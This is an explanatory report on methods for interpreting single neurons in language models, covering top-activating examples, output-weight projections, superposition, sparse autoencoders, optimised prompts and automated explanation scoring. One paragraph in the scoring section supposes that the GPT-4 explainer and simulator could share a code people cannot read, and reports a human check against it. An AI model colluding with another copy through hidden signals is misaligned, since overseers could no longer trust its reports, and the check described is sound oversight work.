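# Interpreting individual neurons from top-activating examples and from weights

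## What does it mean to explain a single neuron?

A neuron in a language model is a small unit of computation that reduces a long list of numbers to a single number, uses that number to scale a second list, and adds the result to the model's running state. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) closely examines the medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. This version has 98,304 neurons. Training sets their weights. Engineers do not assign them roles, so anyone who wants to know what a particular neuron does has to work it out afterwards.

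That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers mostly study a single neuron in one of two ways. They run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the neuron's output is highest, called its top-activating examples. Or they inspect the weights that connect the neuron to the rest of the network. The two methods can give the same neuron labels that sound like opposites. Understanding how requires knowing what a neuron computes and where its result goes.

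### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process every token position in the text. Most research on neurons uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which works on each position separately. The neurons discussed in this report are in the MLP part.

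Both parts "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "write" to it by adding a vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. An added vector stays in the sum unless a later part adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the stream by a token's row gives that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Because the logits come from a multiplication, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the same matrix shows which tokens' logits the neuron would raise or lower. Researchers call this a vocabulary projection.

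### The formulas

Let x be the residual stream at one token position, after a normalisation step that rescales it. A plain neuron, the kind in GPT-2, has an input weight vector w_in, a single number b called the bias, and an output weight vector w_out. It computes:

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

contribution = activation × w_out

The dot product w_in · x is large when the stream points in the direction of w_in. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function σ to the result. The simplest version of σ, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged; GPT-2 uses a smoother version called GeLU. The contribution is what the neuron adds to the stream. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the input weights determine which inputs activate a neuron, and the output weights determine its effects downstream. These are separate vectors, and the architecture doesn't require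 them to be similar.

Many newer models, among them Llama, OLMo and Gemma, have gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors and multiplies their readings:

activation = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

contribution = activation × w_out

Here σ is usually Swish or GeLU, both of which stay close to zero for negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the multiplication allows the activation to be strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, Swish turns a gate reading of 3 into about 2.86. If the other reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds that multiple of w_out to the stream. If the other reading is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. A gate reading slightly below zero has a weaker effect with the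 opposite sign, since Swish turns −1 into about −0.27.

A gated neuron can therefore do two opposite things in two different kinds of text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. The sign itself is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out makes every positive activation negative without changing the neuron's behaviour. After the flip, a list of the highest activations shows the texts that previously had the lowest.

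### Three questions inside the word "meaning"

People who ask what a neuron means may want to know which inputs activate it, what it writes to the residual stream, or how that changes the model's output. The input weights and bias determine how strongly any given state of the stream activates the neuron, but finding texts that produce such states requires running the model. The output weights determine what the neuron writes, except for the size and sign, which depend on the activation. The effect on the model's output can't be determined from these weights alone, because it also depends on everything else in the stream and on what later layers do with it.

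Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that a description of a component can cover what causes it to activate or what happens after it activates, and preferably covers both. They also separate a vector's direct effect on the logits, through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix, from its indirect effect, which comes from changing the computations of the layers in between. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix captures only the direct effect.

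A very small model is enough to show the three questions coming apart. Its residual stream has three dimensions and its vocabulary has three tokens, "year", "name" and "colour", one for each dimension. The unembedding matrix simply passes each dimension on as the logit of its token, and there is no normalisation. One neuron has these weights:

w_in = (1, 0, 0), b = −0.5, σ = ReLU, w_out = (−0.8, 0, 0)

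Suppose the text so far is "She was born in", and earlier layers have left the stream at (1, 0, 0), which is evidence only for a year. The dot product with w_in is 1. Adding the bias gives 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged as the activation. The neuron therefore contributes 0.5 × (−0.8, 0, 0) = (−0.4, 0, 0) to the stream, which moves it to (0.6, 0, 0) and lowers the logit of "year" from 1.0 to 0.6.

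Someone who collected this neuron's top-activating examples would find passages in which a date is about to come, and would label the neuron "years". That label is accurate, because the neuron activates when the first dimension exceeds 0.5 and no other dimension affects it. Someone who looked only at the output weights would label it "fewer years", which is also accurate, since an activation of size a changes the "year" logit by −0.8a and doesn't change the other two. The first label describes w_in and b, and the second describes w_out, so neither label can be made false by changing the weights that the other describes. They conflict only if a reader takes "years" to mean that the neuron makes years more likely, which the top examples don't show. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron of this kind, which lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050.

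Feeding the toy neuron weaker and stronger evidence for a year shows something that neither label contains.

| First dimension of the stream | Activation | Change to "year" logit | "Year" logit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Above the threshold, the final logit is 0.4 plus one fifth of the incoming value, so more evidence for a year still raises the logit, but by less. The neuron dampens confident predictions of a year, and we can see this only by looking at both weight vectors together.

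The same write from a neuron can change the output by different amounts. In the "born in" example, the neuron writes −0.4 and the probability of "year" falls from about 58% to about 48%, though "year" is still the most likely token. If a later layer adds 3 to the first dimension, the neuron still writes −0.4, but the probability falls only from about 96.5% to about 94.8%.

Researchers measure this kind of difference in a real model by ablation. They remove a component, or one of its contributions, then run the model again and compare the outputs. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which in the first example raises the "year" logit from 0.6 to 1.0. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset. If the toy neuron's average were 0.05, mean ablation would raise the logit to 0.96. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly use mean ablation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse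 in the Neuron Basis*. They note that zero ablation is simpler but may put the model into states that do not occur in normal use. Unlike a vocabulary projection, an ablation includes indirect effects, because the later layers run again on the altered stream.

### Neurons that respond to several things

The toy neuron responds to one thing, but many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *DUNE* (2026) reports similar cases in Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, including a neuron that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages.

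Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it activates strongly on two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. A mixed list of top examples would not be enough, since it shows only what activates the neuron. Whether two concepts are unrelated is also a human judgement. The same survey allows that a model may have concepts that people have no word for, so some neurons that look mixed may follow a single pattern that the reader doesn't recognise.

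The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the features lie along directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Because the angles aren't exactly right, there is interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active as well. Interference does little harm if features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when the features were frequently active, but stored more of them, with some interference, when they were rare.

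It is still an open question whether this accounts for polysemantic neurons in large models, and Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. One neuron, which can only be on or off, has to help predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

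If neurons mix features, one remedy is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each vector of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is an SAE feature, and the number f is how active that feature is at the given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features at once. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a run with 4,096 features, most of which they judged easier to interpret than the neurons.

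### Why researchers still study neurons

Besides mixed examples, comparisons between models give reason to doubt that the neuron is the right unit. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. They take this as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

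But neurons have advantages that learned features lack. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are special in the computation. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate it, adjust the matrices around it, and get the same model. A neuron is also part of the model itself, with weights that anyone can look up, whereas an SAE needs training and only approximates the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

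Recent experiments have also weakened the belief that neurons are too entangled to interpret. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were nearly sufficient, which is about as good as the result for SAE features. Neurons had looked worse than SAE features in earlier work partly because researchers used the MLP layer's output, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. This made the sets about a hundred times larger than using the neurons' activations.

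Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP layer's computation. In late layers, around half or more of the feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Learned features were still better at capturing very specific patterns. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Another test measured how easily an evaluator could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores when the examples came from the whole range.

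## How are top-activating examples collected, and what do they leave out?

Most written descriptions of neurons are based on a short list of texts from the very top of the activation range. A researcher collects the list in six steps:

1. Choose a corpus and cut it into passages.
2. Run the model over every passage.
3. Record the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Keep the k passages that contain the highest activations.
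5. Remove duplicates, so that a licence notice copied across many web pages doesn't fill the list.
6. Show each remaining passage with the text around its peak, usually with a colour on each token for its activation.

One run covers every neuron in the model. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 2 million tokens produce almost 200 billion neuron activations. Storing them all is rarely practical, so researchers commonly keep a running list of the k highest for each neuron and discard the rest.

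Only text in the corpus can appear on the list. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations, with FineWeb, a large collection of web text. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) objects to corpus samples in general, because nobody can fully describe the population of texts they represent and because they may overlap with the model's training data. It also criticises the usual alternative, a handful of prompts written from a template, because the results depend on wording details that researchers don't state.

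Properties that are separate elsewhere can also occur together in a corpus. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out that if a concept occurs mainly in one language in the corpus, the top examples can't show whether a neuron responds to the concept or to the language. Neuron 221 of the language model BERT is a well-known case of dependence on the corpus, as its top examples follow different patterns in different datasets.

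The number of top-activating examples collected, k, is small. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) mention that OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 used five text excerpts, and that two programs that describe neurons in image models used 15 and 100 images. In a corpus of 2 million tokens, even 100 examples are just the top 0.005%.

Context length matters because a neuron may depend on earlier words. In a model that predicts the next token, attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so text after the token where a neuron's activation peaks can't affect that activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, replaced the tokens of short prompts one at a time to see which mattered. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while a neuron in layer 17 depended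 on earlier ones. If the collected passages are too short, a neuron that depends on much earlier text may never activate strongly.

The last choice is whether to keep examples from one end of the activation range or both. The highest activations are usually enough for a plain GeLU neuron, because GeLU never falls below about −0.17. A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, so a researcher needs the k lowest activations as well.

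### From images to text

The method comes from research on image models. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the nine strongest activations of each feature map, the rough counterpart of a neuron, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, formalised the method as finding the images x that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is a layer's vector of activations and eᵢ picks out neuron i. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human reader's judgement with a comparison against Broden, a dataset in which people had labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure marks the areas where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the labelled areas, according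 to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the shared area is more than 4% of the two areas combined. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues automated the description of language-model neurons by having GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

This early work gave reasons to be cautious about top-activating examples. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map whose top image patches seemed to have little in common. When they traced the activation back to the pixels, they saw that it came from grass in the background. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ, the direction of a single neuron, with a random direction, which mixes many neurons, and the top images looked just as coherent. Coherent top images are therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a natural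 unit.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), by contrast, found that randomly rotating a layer's axes made its units match the Broden concept labels significantly less well. Both results can be true if people see a pattern in almost any short list of images and matching labels over a whole dataset is a stricter test.

### When the extreme misrepresents the whole

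Top examples are most misleading for neurons that respond to several things. Suppose a neuron fires on 20,000 of the 2 million tokens in a corpus. Meaning A accounts for 18,000 of the firings, with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Meaning B accounts for the other 2,000, with an average of 4 and the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the firings are distributed roughly like this:

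| Activation | Firings for A | Firings for B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 410 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 8,590 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 8,590 | 45 |
| 3 to 4 | 410 | 955 |
| 4 to 5 | about 1 | 955 |
| Above 5 | 0 | 45 |

The 20 highest activations are above about 5.16. That is more than six standard deviations above A's average, so the expected number of A texts that high, out of 18,000, is about 0.000002. The top 20 are therefore all B, even though A texts account for 36,000 of the 44,000 units of total activation, or about 82%. A somewhat larger k doesn't help, because a reader would have to go through about 1,100 examples before expecting to see the first A.

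Total activation is only a rough guide to importance, because the same activation can matter more in one text than in another. Oikarinen and Weng measured importance more directly in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. (The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the right answer.) They define a neuron's impact on an image as:

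impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Each change is what the neuron's presence adds, as a fraction of the model's total over all the images. A positive impact means that the neuron improves the prediction. To find how much of the impact comes from the top, they added up the sizes of the impacts, ignoring their signs, over the images that activate the neuron most, and divided by the sum over all images. On average across neurons, they found:

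| Images, from the highest activation down | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images has almost nine times the impact of an average image, but they are so few that together they account for about 0.25% of the total. The top images matter more in later layers, with the top 10% accounting for 12% of the impact in the first layer, where it is spread almost evenly, and 39% in the last group of layers.

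These figures come from a single image classifier. A language-model neuron that is inactive on 99% of tokens could have a more concentrated impact. But the pattern in the A/B example occurs in practice. Oikarinen and Weng describe neuron 136 in ResNet-50, which activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Earlier methods described only its response to snow.

People also find it hard to judge a unit's less extreme activations from its most extreme examples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave participants the most and least activating images for a unit and asked which of two new images activated it more. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the new images were also extremes, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came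 from the 99th percentile and fell further at lower percentiles.

### Inputs that the corpus doesn't contain

No value of k can reveal an input that isn't in the corpus. If a trigger occurs on average once in a billion tokens, about 499 out of 500 corpora of 2 million tokens would lack it. A corpus of 500 million tokens would still lack it about 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it would require about 3 billion tokens. But the trigger would appear about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens of training data, which may be enough for a model to learn a response to it.

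### Sampling across the activation range

One way to fix the A/B problem is to also show examples where the neuron fires less strongly. A few texts from each row of the table of firings would reveal A. A plain random sample of the corpus would not work, because 20 random tokens contain only 0.2 firings on average.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, faced this problem when they paid people to judge whether images contained a concept. To test an explanation over all inputs, they used importance sampling. They picked images more often if the images strongly activated the neuron and a model that was cheap to run predicted that they contained the concept, then gave these images less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. This was about as accurate as uniform sampling with 30 times as many images.

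If no model that takes little compute is available, one proposal is to pick each input with probability roughly proportional to the square of its activation's distance from the average. For the A/B neuron, 20 inputs picked this way would include about 14 A texts and 6 B texts.

Turning such a sample into a description is harder. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a 2023 method for image models, divides a neuron's activation range into five bands and describes each separately, using 15 concepts per neuron. In an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, these descriptions predicted the activations of ResNet-50 neurons with a correlation of 0.15, barely better than the 0.14 of a similar method that covers only the highest activations. Both methods took their concepts from the Broden dataset, which Oikarinen and colleagues suspect lacks the animal species and other specific concepts that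 late layers respond to.

Sampling across the activation range can still miss a rare meaning that produces ordinary activations. Suppose the A/B neuron also fires 50 times for a third meaning, C, with activations around 2. The band from 1 to 3 contains more than 17,000 firings, so a sample of 20 texts from it would include a C text only about one time in twenty. No sample from the corpus can include a trigger that never appears in it.

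### Linear explanations

Oikarinen and Weng's own remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the concept is present in the input. The A/B neuron would be described as 2 × A + 4 × B, which includes both meanings and shows that B activates the neuron more strongly. The probabilities come from either human labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A regression then finds which concepts best predict the activation over its whole range, and a search keeps at most ten of them, stopping earlier if another concept would improve the prediction too little.

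For ResNet-50, on images not used for fitting, the predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.38 using SigLIP and 0.29 using human labels. The best of three earlier methods reached 0.19. Using several concepts per neuron explains only part of the gain. In the 2025 study with human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues limited the linear method to a single concept, and it still had the highest average correlation, at 0.19, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for four other methods. Two of those methods used large language models to write detailed descriptions. The researchers think the linear method did best because it was the only one fitted to the whole range of activations, while the language models wrote descriptions too specific to the top images.

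A stricter test shows that explanations still miss much of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with those predicted from its explanation and measured how far this preserved the network's loss on each image. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the average activation would score 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07, and the best earlier method scored 0.02.

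The method can only use concepts on its list, and a weighted sum can't show that a neuron activates only when two concepts appear together. Both studies tested it only on image models. Like a list of top examples, a linear explanation covers only what activates the neuron, and only on the inputs in the dataset.

### Prompts optimised to activate a neuron

Another remedy does without the corpus and constructs an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. This was common for image models long before it worked for text, because an image can change by small amounts while a token can only be swapped for another. Thompson and colleagues call their version for text "fluent dreaming". It maximises this quantity:

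score = activation − λ × average surprise per token

Surprise measures how unlikely each token is under the language model, given the ones before it, and λ sets how much the search favours fluent text. The search starts from eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of λ. In each round, it uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries 32 single swaps per prompt, and keeps the best result for each λ. It runs for 300 rounds and restarts occasionally because it easily gets stuck.

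Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, called L10.N5, which responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Across 60 runs, the search also found the Spanish "ejemplo", misspellings such as "exmaple", and odd combinations such as "ie for example". These combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several separate phrases.

The researchers compared these prompts with the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. Even when the prompts were about as surprising as ordinary text, they reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages. But when the targets were random directions in the residual stream and the prompts had to stay reasonably fluent, searching 100 million tokens of the Pile worked slightly better than optimisation.

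Optimised prompts can find inputs that the corpus lacks, but they make the A/B problem worse because the optimisation favours an even more extreme B. For example, L10.N5 responds mainly to example-related phrases at activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts activate it below that level. Optimised prompts can also be hard to interpret. The strongest ones for another Pythia neuron, L3.N1000, contained words like "subsystem", list markers like "1:" and the word "depending", and the researchers could not work out what they had in common.

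A single run of the search is also unreliable. The highest activation it found for L10.N5 varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts, so a researcher who ran it once might have missed the "example" meaning. In 2026, Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient-guided search that fluent dreaming builds on, using SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They found that runs from the same starting prompt typically reached activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation in the dataset.

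ADAPT builds its starting prompts from likely next tokens and develops several groups of prompts separately. For 79% of 486 SAE features, it found a prompt that activated the feature more strongly than the one fluent dreaming found. Human raters could nearly always understand the prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example. But SAE training is meant to give each feature a single meaning, so these results may not carry over to neurons with several meanings.

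Computing time limits how widely researchers can use optimised prompts. One run of fluent dreaming took about 200 seconds on one GPU, so one run for each of 100,000 neurons would take about 231 days at that rate. A single pass over a corpus finds top-activating examples for all of them.

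## How are written explanations scored on unseen text?

A written explanation of what a neuron's top-activating examples have in common can be tested on new text. If the explanation is "days of the week", a researcher can predict where the neuron should activate in text that wasn't used to write the explanation, then compare the predictions with the real activations. Doing this by hand for every neuron in a model would take far too long, so researchers have language models write the explanations and make the predictions.

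Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the standard version of this test at OpenAI. They studied GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and used GPT-4 to explain its neurons and test the explanations:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with an activation value next to each token, and writes a short explanation.
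2. Simulate: in a separate run, GPT-4 reads only the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score: a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all tokens in the new excerpts.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that, for the first step, the OpenAI team took the excerpts from 60,000 random passages of GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long.

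### A correlation worked by hand

Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the new text is "See you on Tuesday night". The simulator predicts 10 for "Tuesday" and 0 for everything else. Both rows of activations happen to average 2, so the deviations are easy to work out:

| Token | Real activation | Deviation | Predicted activation | Deviation | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
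| See | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| you | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| on | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| night | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The products add up to 40. The squared deviations add up to 26 for the real activations and 80 for the predicted ones. The score is therefore:

40 / √(26 × 80) ≈ 0.88

A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0. Doubling all the predictions, or adding 5 to each, would leave the score at 0.88, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right. The score can also stay high when the explanation misses a weaker activation. Here the explanation doesn't account for the neuron's activation on "night", which is half as strong as on "Tuesday", but the score is still high because "Tuesday" alone contributes 16 of the 26 units of squared deviation.

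### Top excerpts or random excerpts

Which explanation scores highest can depend on the choice of new excerpts. According to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the OpenAI team used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with very high activations and five random ones. This is called top-and-random scoring, and the alternative is to use only random excerpts.

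The neuron from the previous section that fires often but weakly for meaning A, and rarely but strongly for meaning B, shows how much this matters. Suppose one explanation describes only A and another only B, and a perfect simulator predicts 1 wherever the described meaning occurs and 0 elsewhere. In a top-and-random set of ten 64-token excerpts, each top excerpt would have one B firing of about 5.5, and we would expect about six ordinary A firings in the set as a whole. The scores would be roughly:

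| Explanation | Whole corpus | Five top and five random excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| "B" | 0.54 | 0.93 |

The explanation that covers 90% of the firings scores higher than "B" on the whole corpus but much lower than "B" on the top-and-random set. An explainer that sees only top examples will write "B", and top-and-random scoring will then give it the higher score.

Most neurons rarely fire, so random excerpts contain few firings. Five random excerpts would contain only about three firings of the A/B neuron, and about 73% of such samples would have no B. A reliable score would need many more excerpts, and simulation takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) mention another reason for including top excerpts in *Automated Interpretability*. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and top-and-random scores show how well the method might work if researchers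 solved that problem.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI released an explanation and a score for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). Its announcement reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, most of them "not very interesting". Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, which is less than 0.6% of the total. The vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons.

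A low score can mean that the explanation is bad, that the simulator is weak, or that the neuron has no short description. All three seem to contribute. OpenAI reports that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt, showing the plain excerpt followed by its most activating tokens instead of listing every token with its activation. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 it made no significant difference.

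The choice of unit matters more. For layer 10, the OpenAI team searched for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, shifted the direction to raise the correlation between its actual and simulated activations, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.718 for the resulting directions and 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search selects directions that score well, so the gap doesn't show that the model uses them.

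One copy of a model writes the explanation and another makes the predictions, so the two could in principle share a code that people can't read. The OpenAI team checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

### Baselines and ablation scoring

Some neurons respond to particular tokens whatever the context, and a lookup table can describe them without a written explanation. For each token, the table predicts the neuron's average activation on that token. An explanation that predicts activations no better than the table may have captured only which tokens matter. The comparison also helps to find neurons that depend on context. Dan Mossing, one of the OpenAI researchers, used token baselines to find neurons that respond to similes.

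Mossing also tested a baseline that multiplies a neuron's input weights by the token embeddings to estimate how strongly each token would activate the neuron, without running the model on any text. This estimate ignores everything that earlier layers add to the residual stream, so it should work best near the start of the model.

Correlation treats an error in the predicted activations as equally serious whether or not it affects the model's output. Ablation scoring takes the output into account. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, run the rest of the model, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation at every token:

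ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

The change is a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are), averaged over token positions. If the simulated activations cause a change of 0.002 and the average activation causes a change of 0.010, the score is 0.8. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the OpenAI team mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes more computing power and the two methods agreed reasonably well.

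### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, since the scoring model has to handle every token separately. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. They designed these tests for SAE features, which are inactive on almost all text, so an explanation mainly has to separate active from inactive cases.

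In detection, the scoring model reads the explanation and a few passages, then predicts which passages activate the unit. For "days of the week", it should pick "See you on Tuesday night" and reject "The soup needs more salt". In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. It should accept the first passage if "Tuesday" is marked and reject it if "See" is marked. Random guessing is right half the time in both tests when active and inactive cases are equally common.

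Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages for each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 inactive ones. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations against the features' activations.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

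The tests can give very different scores to the same explanation. One feature, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only requires telling a marked web address from other marked text, which is easy, but a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the feature. Another feature, described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The description fits the marked verbs well, but such verbs also occur in many passages where the feature is inactive.

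None of these tests is good at catching explanations that are slightly too broad. EleutherAI, which developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is wrong about every other "stop", but random inactive passages seldom contain the word, so the error rarely shows up. Catching it would require inactive passages chosen to resemble the active ones.

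Explanations written from examples across the activation range, including weak ones, had a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for explanations written from top examples alone. For a feature that responds to the word "buffer", the top examples led to an explanation about things that separate or protect. The wider sample also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and the explanation based on it raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But a wider sample can hide a pattern. One feature's top examples were clearly about food, but the wider sample led only to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored barely above chance.

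Neurons scored much lower than SAE features. Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token, to make neurons about as sparse as SAE features. In Gemma 2 9B, these neurons had a median fuzzing score of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for features of the largest SAE and 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons scored 0.55.

### Smaller models and several explanations per neuron

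Another way to cut costs is to train small models for the job. Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability startup, did this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as generating several explanations for each neuron from different subsets of its top examples and scoring them all. Choi's team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the highest-scoring explanations to produce an inexpensive explainer and an inexpensive simulator.

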